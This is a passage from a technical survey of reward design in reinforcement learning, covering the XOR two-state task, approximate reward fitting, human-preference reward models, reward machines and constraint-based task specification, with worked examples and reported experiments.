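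|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | No |
| 0.1 for a1 in s0, 0.1 for a2 in s1 | 0.526 | 1 | 0 | 0.474 | 1.50 | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| 0.1 for a1 in either state | 1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0 | 1.50 | 2 of 4 | No |

The last two rewards have the same squared error and the same pair count, although one trains the agent to do the task and the other trains it to do something the designer rejected. Both have a higher squared error than a reward from which the agent learns nothing.

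Checking only the optimal policies is the right test if the designer will train one agent until it finds the optimum. She should add a margin, because the test also passes a reward under which pi12 leads by only a billionth. If she wants to score agents that other people have trained, the pair count is closer to what she needs, and by that measure no Markov reward does better than chance.

### The smallest change to an existing reward

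Often a designer already has a reward and wants to change it as little as possible. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this case. The designer has an original reward R̄ and a set of admissible policies. She chooses a new reward R to solve the following problem:

minimise over R: the maximum over π of ‖R̄ − R‖₂ − λ·ρ(π, R̄)

subject to: every deterministic policy that scores within ε of the best under R is admissible, and π is one of these near-optimal policies.

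Here ρ is a policy's score, its value multiplied by 1 − γ, and ‖R̄ − R‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the reward. λ is the weight the designer gives to performance under the original reward. The formula takes the maximum over π because she can't control which near-optimal policy the agent picks, so she has to plan for the worst one.

The constraint doesn't require every admissible policy to be near-optimal, so the problem has a solution even for the XOR task. Suppose the existing reward gives 1 for a1 in either state, which makes pi11 optimal, and let ε be 0.1. To make pi12 optimal by the required margin, the designer can keep the rewards in s0 unchanged, lower the reward for a1 in s1 from 1 to 0.394, and raise the reward for a2 in s1 from 0 to 0.606. The size of this change is 0.856. To make pi21 optimal instead, she can lower the reward for a1 in s0 to 0.405 and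 raise the reward for a2 in s0 to 0.595, a change of 0.841. This change is slightly smaller because s0 gets more discounted visits, so a smaller gap in reward is enough.

With λ = 0, she should therefore choose pi21. But pi12 scores 0.526 under the existing reward, compared with 0.474 for pi21. With λ = 1, the objective is lower for pi12 (0.330) than for pi21 (0.368), so she should choose pi12. The two policies are equally good for the task, so the choice between them depends on the existing reward.

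Finding the smallest change is computationally hard in larger environments. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, even with λ = 0, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest change is at most some number ξ or more than ξ·√((|S|·|A|)^(1−p)), for any constant p between 0 and 1. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within that factor of the smallest. With 100 states and four actions, the factor approaches 20 as p approaches 0.

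This difficulty comes from having to stay close to the original reward when the admissible set may contain exponentially many policies. Tasks that lack a Markov reward are a separate problem, since Banihashem and colleagues mostly study admissible sets that the designer can describe by listing the permitted actions in each state, and some Markov reward always realises such a set. If actions don't affect where the agent goes next, the designer can treat each state separately and the difficulty disappears.

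For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a surrogate. The designer picks one admissible policy and finds the smallest change to the reward that makes every near-optimal policy agree with the chosen one in all the states the chosen one visits. The surrogate's solution is at most (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|) worse than the best one, where μ_min is the smallest non-zero share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state. For the XOR task, the surrogate's solution is as good as the best one. If pi12 beats both unacceptable policies by at least ε, then by the identity pi21 is at least 2ε below pi12, so only one admissible policy can be near-optimal at a time.

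The surrogate is still NP-hard, so Banihashem and colleagues use local search. The search starts from the admissible policy that scores best under the original reward and estimates how much the reward must change to make that policy optimal. Then, for each state the policy visits, it tries banning the policy's action there and finds the best admissible policy that remains. It moves to the new policy and keeps the ban only if this lowers the objective, so the result is never worse than the starting point. The search stops when no single ban lowers the objective.

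They tested the method in three small navigation environments with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the agent must not step on cells at the edge of a cliff. In the second, an attacker might tamper with the action that leads to the most valuable goal, so the designer wants the agent to avoid that action. In the third, the agent earns reward for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The table gives each method's objective value, and lower is better.

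| Environment | Best admissible policy | Policy chosen by Q-value gaps | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Tampered action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

Local search did best or tied for best each time, but favoring small changes to the reward can produce policies that earn less. In the tampering environment, it sends the agent to a goal worth 5 when another admissible goal is worth 10, because the goal worth 5 requires less change to the reward. In the grass environment, it also chooses a goal with a lower total reward. This makes sense if each change is a payment the designer has to make. If she only wants the task done well and can write any reward she likes, staying close to the old reward lowers performance for no benefit.

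### Fitting rewards to scored trajectories

Someone who can't list acceptable policies can often watch an agent and give the whole attempt a score. Return decomposition turns such scores into a reward for each step. Given trajectories with scores G₁, …, G_N, it chooses R to minimise

Σᵢ (Gᵢ − Σₜ R(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ))².

This method also uses least squares, but it fits scored trajectories instead of target values for policies. With two states and two actions, there are four kinds of trajectory, depending on the action used in each state. If all four are equally common, and the scorer gives 1 to trajectories that use a different action in each state and 0 to the others, the fit gives every trajectory 0.5.

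Real data are rarely so balanced, and imbalance can make the result worse than indifference. Suppose the designer scores 100 trajectories each from pi12, pi21 and pi22, but only one from pi11, using discounted returns as before. pi11 now has very little weight in the fit, so the best fit puts nearly all the error there. It assigns 1.94 to pi11, 0.98 to each acceptable policy and 0.02 to pi22. The mean squared error over the 301 trajectories is only 0.013, but an agent that maximises this reward learns pi11.

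If the rare policy is pi21 instead, the mean squared error is still 0.013, but pi21 gets −0.94 and pi12 gets 0.98, so the agent learns an acceptable policy. The designer can't distinguish these cases by their average error, so here too she has to check the optimal policy.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) measured how badly Markov rewards fit history-dependent scores in five simulated tasks. In the Key task, the agent can observe only its position, and it earns no reward in a treasure zone unless it has already visited another zone to collect a key.

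The Markov model, which predicts each step's reward from the current state and action alone, had a mean squared error of 7.764 when predicting the total score of held-out Key trajectories. The three models with memory, which use a recurrent neural network to carry information forward, had errors between 0.360 and 0.488. The errors for single steps were much smaller, at 0.011 for the Markov model and 0.001 for the best model with memory. Most steps in a 100-step trajectory earn nothing, so a model can predict nearly all of them correctly and still get the total badly wrong.

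Early and colleagues also swapped some scores between trajectories to imitate careless labelling. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best memory model did as badly as the Markov model with perfect labels. They did not run this test on the fifth task, a lunar lander, and their scores came from a program rather than people.

In the Key task, a Markov fit must give the treasure zone the same reward whether or not the agent has the key. It can also reward time in the key zone, but that reward continues after the agent has collected the key. Depending on the fitted numbers, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward may go straight to the treasure or stay in the key zone, and both policies have a true score of zero. Collecting more trajectories makes the estimates more precise but doesn't fix this. The remedy is to make the reward depend on a record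 of whether the agent has the key.

### Rewards fitted to human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to score either one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such choices and fit a neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The standard choice model, Bradley–Terry, gives each option a score r and predicts that people prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The fitted reward is therefore also a nearest reward, where the designer has chosen to measure nearness by the likelihood of the recorded choices.

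If the model's scores must come from Markov rewards, it fails on the XOR task just as least squares does. By the identity, pi12's lead over pi11 equals pi21's deficit against pi22, so a reward that favors the acceptable policy in one comparison favors the unacceptable policy in the other by the same margin. If people always prefer an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one and all four comparisons are equally common, the likelihood is highest when every policy has the same score, even though people's answers are perfectly consistent.

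Reward models for chatbots usually score a whole response together with its prompt, so the reward already has access to the history. When such a model fits badly, the cause is usually something other than the Markov restriction, such as cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% preference in each pair. No scoring function could do better, however much of the history it uses, because scores can't represent cyclic preferences.

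The data may also come from people who want different things. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, while 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But when every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their total share of wins. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, for a total of 1.10. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.45, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. This problem arises because one reward has to represent both groups, since a reward could rank the options correctly for either group alone.

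A designer can test for these causes by refitting the model with the whole trajectory as input. If the misfit disappears, the Markov restriction caused it, as it does in the XOR and Key tasks. If the misfit remains, she should check for problems that giving the reward a memory won't fix: cyclic choices, disagreement between people, and a model that is too small or has too little data.

### When a small error guarantees a small loss

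If the task does have a true reward, and the designer's reward differs from it by at most δ for every state and action, then no policy's value is off by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that maximises the designer's reward therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) of true value compared with the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. But this bound depends on the largest error over all states and actions, and fitting procedures usually report only the average error over their data. An agent that maximises the fitted reward may reach states where data are sparse and the error is larger.

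Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Earlier theory sorted rewards into those that make the expert's policy optimal and those that don't. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead grade each reward by how far the value of the expert's policy falls below the best possible value under that reward. This suits approximation because a reward that makes the expert's policy almost optimal counts as almost compatible.

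Compatibility alone does not make a reward safe to train on, because it measures only how far the expert's return falls below the optimum. A reward of zero everywhere is perfectly compatible with every expert, since all policies tie. Multiplying any reward by 0.01 also shrinks the expert's shortfall a hundredfold without changing what the agent learns. To know that an agent within η of the optimum will behave acceptably, the designer also needs every unacceptable policy to fall more than η below the optimum.

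The designer may be unable to measure compatibility from a fixed dataset. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with a two-step environment in which the expert always takes a1, so the data contain no other action. The reward is 1 for any action in s0 or s2 and 0 in s1, and a1 leads from s0 to s1. If a2 also leads from s0 to s1, the expert is optimal, but if a2 leads to s2, the expert earns 1 less than an optimal policy would. The designer could not tell which is true even from infinitely many demonstrations, so Lazzati and colleagues define a best-case and a worst-case compatibility for fixed datasets.

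Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, look for a distance between two rewards that controls the loss in behaviour. The ordinary distance ‖R₁ − R₂‖₂ doesn't do this, because multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative, meanwhile, are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

A STARC distance removes these irrelevant differences before comparing the rewards. It first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping or by how they divide a reward among possible next states. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy π and compute

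c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. The method then divides each standard version by its size, which removes differences of scale, and measures the distance between the results.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. They also bound the loss from using a reward R₂ in place of the true reward R₁. If an agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher value under R₂, the value it loses under R₁ is at most a constant times the distance times the range of policy values under R₁. They prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such switch loses a lot. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both bounds agrees with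 it up to constant factors.

In experiments with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of 32 states and four actions, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, reached 0.778 and 0.782. Estimates in continuous environments are less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance is zero, although the tested rewards were still in the expected order.

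These bounds compare a reward with a true reward, but a task such as XOR has no true Markov reward. In the two-state example, one reward gives 1 for each action that pi12 takes, and another gives 1 for each action that pi21 takes. The two rewards add up to 1 for every action, so they rank the four policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance is 2, the largest possible when the same norm sets the scale and measures the distance. Yet the only optimal policy under each reward is acceptable, and the designer would be equally happy with either. An agent trained on one reward therefore has no loss on the task, even though its loss under the other reward is the largest possible.

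*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result for agents that are very good at optimising. In its setting, the designer's true reward depends on the outcome, and the agent knows the environment and maximises a proxy fixed in advance. An outcome can be a whole trajectory, so the result concerns errors in the proxy and would still apply if the reward depended on history.

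They compare two uninformed baselines. One is the best policy anyone could choose without knowing the environment or the true reward, which usually achieves little but does little harm. The other is the result of expertly optimising a reward unrelated to the true one, which they expect to be much worse. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† between these baselines. Theorem 1 states that, to stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

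(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number q is the average true reward from optimising the unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coin tosses with these two probabilities, a measure of how different they are.

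For example, if V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases require far more information, because specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case some were out of reach. They offer these figures as illustrations, not measurements. The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. Theorem 2 lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but the groups must still be independent. Real preferences have far more structure, so the theorem shows how a slightly wrong reward could lead to catastrophe, but not that it usually does.

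Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. In their Theorem 3, a penalty keeps the agent's choice of policy close to the uninformed baseline. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, there are proxies with arbitrarily little information that let the agent beat the baseline under a suitable penalty. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be, and one that is too weak could bring the catastrophe back.

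## Giving the reward a memory

Relaxing a task and approximating it both keep a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A designer can instead keep the task and add the relevant history to the state. In the two-state example, whether a2 is right in s1 depends on what the agent did in s0. If the state records that earlier action, the reward can depend on it and still be Markov. The same approach suits the Key task and the robot that must go all the way round an obstacle.

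If the reward may depend on the whole history, one that expresses the task exists under fairly weak conditions. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer whose preferences over histories obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a number called utility. The reward for each step can then be how much that step changes the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require a complete record of the history, which a bounded agent or designer can't keep. In practice, the designer needs to find out how little of the history the reward can depend on and still express the task.

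### Rewards for behaviour that extends over time

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, gave an algorithm that works this out. They study non-Markovian reward decision processes, which have ordinary states, actions and transition probabilities, but whose reward at each step depends on all the states so far. Because there are infinitely many histories, the designer can't write such a reward as a table, and instead writes a finite list of formulas about the past and attaches a reward to each. At every step, the agent receives the rewards of all the formulas that are true.

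The formulas come from a temporal logic with operators such as "previously" (at the step before), "once" (at some point so far) and "since". Suppose a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has requested it. The formula "coffee delivered now, and once requested" rewards every delivery after the first request, including unwanted ones. To reward only the first delivery after a request, the designer adds the condition that, as of the previous step, no coffee had been delivered since the request.

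The algorithm works backwards from the formulas. Suppose the agent receives a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The current state can record whether P was true two steps ago only if the previous state recorded whether P was true one step before it. Repeating this reasoning produces a list of all the facts about the past that can affect a reward. The algorithm attaches these facts to the states as labels and keeps only the combinations the agent can reach. If P and Q are the only facts that describe a state, the four original states become 12.

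The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same transition probabilities as the original problem, and it assigns each history the same reward as the original does. An optimal policy for it is therefore also optimal for the original problem, even when compared with policies that use the whole history. The agent needs no new sensor, because it can update the label from the states it already observes.

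Each state may need up to 2^L labels, where L is the total length of the formulas. A reward for P having been true exactly n steps ago requires 2^n labels, or 1,024 for n = 10, because the agent must remember whether P held at each of the last n steps. Other rewards depend on the distant past but need almost no memory. Bacchus and colleagues point out that tracking whether "the agent has reached G at some point" takes one bit, although an agent relying on raw history would have to store an unlimited amount of it.

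### Reward machines

In a more recent version of this idea, the designer specifies the memory directly. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Machines*, is a finite automaton. It has a finite set U of memory states, including a starting state, a rule for moving between them, and a separate Markov reward function for each state. A labelling function lists the relevant events in each step, such as "picked up coffee", and the rule uses them to determine the next memory state.

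1. The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′.
2. The labelling function lists the events that occurred.
3. The agent receives the reward that the current memory state u assigns to (s, a, s′).
4. The machine moves from u to a new memory state u′ that depends on the events.

In one example, an agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one memory state for before the agent has the coffee and one for after. Entering the office earns a reward of 1 in the second state and nothing in the first, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode.

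The agent learns on pairs (s, u), of which there are at most |S| × |U|. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so Q-learning and other standard algorithms work unchanged. An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with a single memory state.

An agent with access to the machine can also learn faster. After each real step, it can calculate what the same step would have earned in every other memory state and update its estimates for all of them. Extra memory states then mostly add computation, because the agent doesn't have to repeat each step in every one.

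### The two-state task with a memory

In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), Abel, Barreto and colleagues resolved the two-state counterexample with what Bowling and colleagues call a simple state-construction procedure. The smallest construction that works adds one state by splitting s1 into two versions, one for when the agent has just taken a1 in s0 and one for a2. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action in s1 differs from the one it just took in s0.

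With a discount factor of 0.9, pi12 and pi21 now earn 4.737 each, and pi11 and pi22 earn 0. The identity V(pi11) + V(pi22) = V(pi12) + V(pi21) no longer holds, because the policies visit different states. pi11 and pi12 pass through one version of s1, and pi21 and pi22 pass through the other.

This reward also makes some policies optimal that the designer never considered. An agent can follow pi12 on one round trip and pi21 on the next and still earn 4.737. Both actions tie in s0, so an agent that breaks ties at random will keep switching. The original task lists only stationary policies, so it doesn't settle whether switching is acceptable. It probably is if the designer only cares about each round trip, but it isn't if the actions represent a lasting convention, such as which side of a corridor to use.

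She can rule out switching by recording the agent's first action instead. The first action earns 1 either way, and each later action earns 1 if it fits the policy the agent started with. pi12 and pi21 then earn 10, pi11 and pi22 earn 5.263, and an agent that switches loses at least one reward. This takes five states: the start, plus s0 and s1 with each of the two possible records.

Rewarding every action that differs from the previous one would also rule out switching, since both acceptable policies alternate between a1 and a2. Recording the previous action also takes five states, but it changes what the agent should do after a mistake. If an agent following pi12 accidentally repeats a1, its best option is to continue with pi21, whereas with the first-action record it would be to return to pi12.

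The grid tasks work the same way if the designer records the first direction and rewards each later step in that direction:

| Task | Record | Original states | States with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different action in each state, switching allowed | Last action in s0 | 2 | 3 |
| Different action in each state, no switching | First action | 2 | 5 |
| Go round an obstacle on a ring of eight cells | First direction | 8 | 17 |
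| Always move the same direction on a 5 × 5 grid | First direction | 25 | 101 |

With memory, only two behaviours are optimal on the ring, whereas a Markov reward without memory makes at least 256 policies optimal. On the open grid, the memory still works after the agent slips sideways, because it records the direction the agent chose rather than where it ended up. The earlier solution, which permitted certain directions in each cell, does not work after such a slip.

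### Which tasks a memory can express

When the agent's moves have no random outcomes, one method works for almost any set of acceptable policies. The machine keeps a list of the acceptable policies that fit everything the agent has done so far. The reward is −1 at the step when the list becomes empty and 0 at every other step. Every acceptable policy therefore earns 0, and an unacceptable policy earns less unless it differs from an acceptable one only in states it never visits. The method fails only in that case, which no reward can fix. The machine may need as many as 2^k memory states for k acceptable policies, though simple tasks need far fewer.

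A reward that depends on history can still fail to express a task when outcomes are random. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it stays for the rest of the episode, and the designer wants it to use a different action in each room. Each episode includes only one of the rooms, so even a reward that uses the full history can't depend on what the agent would have done in the other. A policy's value is then the average of two numbers, one that depends only on its action in the first room and one that depends only on its action in the second. The four policies therefore obey the same identity as before.

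Some realistic requirements have this form. A designer might want a lending program to treat applicants from two groups alike, whichever decision it makes. If each episode contains one applicant, no record of that episode can show whether the program is consistent, so the record would have to carry over from one applicant to the next.

### Counting

A finite automaton has a fixed number of memory states, so it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, which no reward machine can express. A machine can count up to a fixed limit, but it needs another memory state for each number.

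*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the automaton with a monitor that can store numbers. The monitor is specified in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check whether a running system's events follow a specification. In the main experiment, an agent on a grid finds a number N at the square marked A, then has to visit B, then C, and then D exactly N times. With N at most 10, an ordinary reward machine would need about 31 memory states: one before A, ten for the possible values of N while the agent looks for B, ten while it looks for C, and ten for the number of visits to D remaining. The Runtime Monitoring Language specification stays the same length whatever the limit on N.

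Agents using the monitor learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Donnelly and colleagues compared them with agents using counting reward automata, an earlier method with built-in counters. Those agents failed when N was above 3 because the researchers had defined the automata's events only for values up to 3. They acknowledge that the cutoff was arbitrary and argue that any higher cutoff would cause the same problem at a larger N.

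N never exceeded 10, so the experiment is less convincing as evidence that agents can learn with unlimited memory than as evidence that the language makes such tasks easier to write. If N has no limit, there can be infinitely many memory states, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

### Letting the agent observe the memory

The agent usually needs to see the memory too. Donnelly and colleagues tested this on the same task with N fixed at 1. Over 1,000 episodes, agents that could observe the monitor's state learned the task. Agents using RMLGym, an earlier system that hides this state from the agent, did not learn it reliably, because the same action in the same place sometimes brought a reward and sometimes a penalty.

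The three-state solution to the two-state task has a similar problem if the agent can't observe the record. Both actions in s0 then appear to lead to the same state, so Q-learning has no stable basis for choosing between them. If a small error in the estimates changes its choice in s0, what it learned about s1 is no longer correct. Yet an agent needs no memory to follow pi12 or pi21, and a method that compared the total returns of whole policies would find them without observing the record.

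A designer can also give the agent its raw recent history and let a neural network learn what matters. Deep reinforcement learning often does this by feeding in several past frames at once or using a recurrent network. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) objects that such models make the rewards hard to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) also found that a deep Q-network given the last 100 states, which should have covered every step of their tasks, did worse than agents that used a reward machine.

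### Learning the machine from rewards

If the designer can't write the reward machine herself, an algorithm has to infer it while the agent trains. She may be able to score behaviour but not state the rule behind her scores, or the rewards may come from a system she didn't build.

Krug and Neider's algorithm starts by assuming a machine with one memory state. When the agent receives a reward that this machine didn't predict, the algorithm saves the trajectory as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, trying one memory state, then two, and so on. The agent restarts learning with the new machine. In the two-state task, taking a1 in s1 earns 0 when it follows a1 and 1 when it follows a2. A machine with one memory state can't predict both rewards, so a solver that had access to the actions would move on to two memory states.

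Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines also remove the need for a labelling function, which someone must otherwise write for each environment. Their conditions refer directly to the state, for example "x is at least 2 and less than 3", and the solver can find the numbers. The user must still choose the general form of the conditions and how many each memory state may use. Because the conditions don't refer to actions, the two-state task would need a state that included the last action.

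In one test, an agent in an office grid of 165 cells had to visit two rooms and return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. Ordinary Q-learning did badly, while the agent that inferred its own machine learned an optimal policy. One version of the algorithm found a machine with one fewer memory state than the true one, but the two machines gave the same rewards on every possible trajectory because the episode ended before the missing state could affect them. Agents did well but not optimally in continuous environments, including one where a car had to climb one hill, stop in the valley and climb the other.

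Noisy rewards are a problem for this approach because the solver can treat noise as a hidden rule and keep adding memory states to fit it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) addresses this by having the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. Its algorithm counts a trajectory as a counterexample only if some reward differs from its predicted average by more than a known bound on the noise.

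Corazza and colleagues tested the new algorithm in a mining game, where the agent had to find equipment, collect ore and sell it at a varying price, and in a farming task with a fixed sequence of steps. It learned an optimal policy in both. An earlier algorithm, designed for noise-free rewards, ran out of time in both. A third approach, which replayed each surprising trajectory several times and averaged the rewards, was slower in the mining game and got stuck in the farming task, where the same trajectory rarely occurred twice. When they removed the noise, all three did equally well.

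These results have weaker guarantees than the experiments might suggest. Both learning algorithms converge only in the limit, after the agent has seen the relevant sequences often enough, and neither proof bounds how long this takes. The algorithm for noisy rewards also needs the noise bound in advance, which a designer whose rewards come from human scorers would have to guess. It can also fail if the noise in one reward hides another. For example, it can't reliably separate a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1.

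### Combining several machines

A task with several history-dependent goals needs a record of the relevant history for each goal. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate reward for each goal but combines the goals' reward machines into one. If each of d machines has m memory states, the combined machine can have m^d states. The paper reduces this number by merging memory states that always lead to the same rewards and leaving out combinations that the agent can't reach.

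The test environment is a grid of 25 cells with two buttons, A and B. One goal rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. When each goal counts only once, each machine has four memory states. The two machines therefore have up to 16 combinations of memory states, which across 25 cells makes up to 400 states before any pruning. The agent tries to find the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which the reward for one goal can't be increased without reducing the reward for the other.

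In one version, the agent could complete the second sequence any number of times but the first only once. After 50,000 steps, an agent that learned only from its actual experience had found just a couple of the best trade-offs. An agent that also calculated what each step would have earned in every other memory state found all of them, but needed much more computing time. The advantage was less clear when the agent could repeat both sequences. The agent that made the extra calculations again found all the best trade-offs, but when Aronis and colleagues ran the policies in episodes of 200 steps, the agent that learned only from experience scored better on two of three quality measures.

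With several rewards, the combined memory may also be too small for the best policies. An agent might complete B, A, A five times before turning to the other goal, which requires it to count to five. The machine returns to its starting state after each completion, so it doesn't keep that count. Its memory is enough to determine every reward, but the agent needs more memory to carry out the trade-off.

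## Using constraints or several rewards

A reward with a memory can express the XOR task, but the agent then has to learn on a larger set of states. Constraints don't require extra states. The designer writes two or more ordinary Markov reward functions and accepts a policy if the total for each one reaches a limit she has set. In the two-state example, she can count how often the agent uses a2 and require the count to fall within a range. No single reward can express this requirement, because maximising a total always pushes it to one end of its possible range.

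Engineers already state many tasks with constraints. A constrained Markov decision process usually has one reward to maximise and limits on other totals. Gan and Mandal (2026) mention energy budgets, safety thresholds and service-level targets in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Such limits have units that people can check, whereas a weight that trades a car's fuel against its travel time is hard to interpret on its own.

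### Separating acceptable policies from the rest

Miura works out when constraints can express a given set of acceptable policies. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of |S| × |A| numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A constraint requires the policy's value under some reward to be at least c, which limits the point to one side of a flat boundary, a half-space. Several constraints limit it to the region where their half-spaces overlap. The designer needs that region to contain every acceptable policy and no unacceptable one.

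Such a region is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its points. If it contains all the acceptable points, it also contains their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages, so constraints that admit every acceptable policy also admit any unacceptable policy in the hull. A flat boundary separates any other unacceptable policy from the hull, and one constraint can exclude it. Constraints can therefore express the task if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the hull, and the designer needs at most one constraint per unacceptable policy.

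A single constraint is enough only if the convex hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies don't meet, which is essentially the condition for range realisation. In the XOR task, the two hulls meet at the midpoint, so the designer needs at least two constraints.

For deterministic policies, constraints always work as long as no unacceptable policy shares an occupancy measure with an acceptable one. This is because a deterministic policy's occupancy measure can't be an average of different occupancy measures. The policies in such an average could never take an action that the deterministic policy never takes. They would therefore take the same action as it does in the start state, reach the same next states, take the same actions there, and so on, so they would all have the same occupancy measure.

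This argument also shows how to write the constraints. To exclude a policy, the designer gives a reward of 1 for every action that differs from that policy's choice. The excluded policy earns 0 and every policy with a different occupancy measure earns more, so requiring a small enough positive minimum excludes only that policy.

Miura's constraints for the XOR task have this form. One reward gives 1 for each use of a2, with a lower limit of 2. The other gives −1 for each use of a2, with a lower limit of −8, which amounts to at most 8 uses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four policies compare as follows:

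| Policy | Discounted uses of a2 | At least 2 | At most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi11 | 0 | No | Yes |
| pi12 | 4.74 | Yes | Yes |
| pi21 | 5.26 | Yes | Yes |
| pi22 | 10 | Yes | No |

Whether limits work depends on what the designer counts. For the mirror-image task, which accepts pi11 and pi22, counting a2 doesn't work because the totals for the unacceptable policies fall between those for the acceptable ones. The designer can instead count how often the agent takes the action pi12 would take. The totals for pi11, pi12, pi21 and pi22 are then 5.26, 10, 0 and 4.74, so limits of 2 and 8 again accept only pi11 and pi22.

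Constraints can express all 15 sets of policies in the two-state example, while range realisation can express 13. In a cycle of four states, constraints can express all 65,535 sets, while range realisation can express 1,881. With constraints, the designer doesn't have to drop an acceptable policy or rank one above another.

One constraint per unacceptable policy could mean a very long list, but limits on one well-chosen total can exclude many policies at once. Take the robot that must go all the way round a ring of eight cells, and suppose it can only move clockwise or counterclockwise. Each of the 254 unacceptable policies ends with the robot moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, so it either returns to the start cell every second step or never returns. Its discounted number of visits to the start cell is therefore 5.26 or 1. Both acceptable policies have 1.76 visits, so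 a lower limit of 1.5 and an upper limit of 2 on this total exclude all 254. Miura gives no algorithm for finding such constraints.

### When the average hides the failure

The guarantee covers only stationary deterministic policies. An agent could toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow pi11 on heads and pi22 on tails. It would never do the task, but its expected number of a2 uses would be 5, well within the limits.

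Adding more constraints can't fix this. A coin toss between pi11 and pi22 has the same average occupancy measure as one between pi12 and pi21, so both have the same expected total under every Markov reward. Any constraints that allow both acceptable policies therefore also allow a coin toss between the unacceptable ones. They also allow an agent that picks an action at random at every step, which has the same occupancy measure and does the task on half of its round trips.

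Adding a total to maximise can make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose a2 uses energy, so the designer asks the agent to take a1 as much as possible within the limits. The agent will then take a2 a discounted total of exactly 2 times, for example by choosing it 38% of the time in s0 and never in s1, which means it fails on 62% of its round trips.

If the designer instead chose an objective that favours pi12, the limits would have no effect. Neither limit is binding at pi12, so an objective that makes pi12 the best policy within the limits also makes it the best policy without them. She would again be keeping one acceptable policy and giving it an ordinary reward.

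### Requiring a deterministic policy

Alternatively, the designer can forbid randomness in the policy. Predictability is often desirable anyway. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) motivates this restriction with the example of a self-driving car, which should not change lanes at random.

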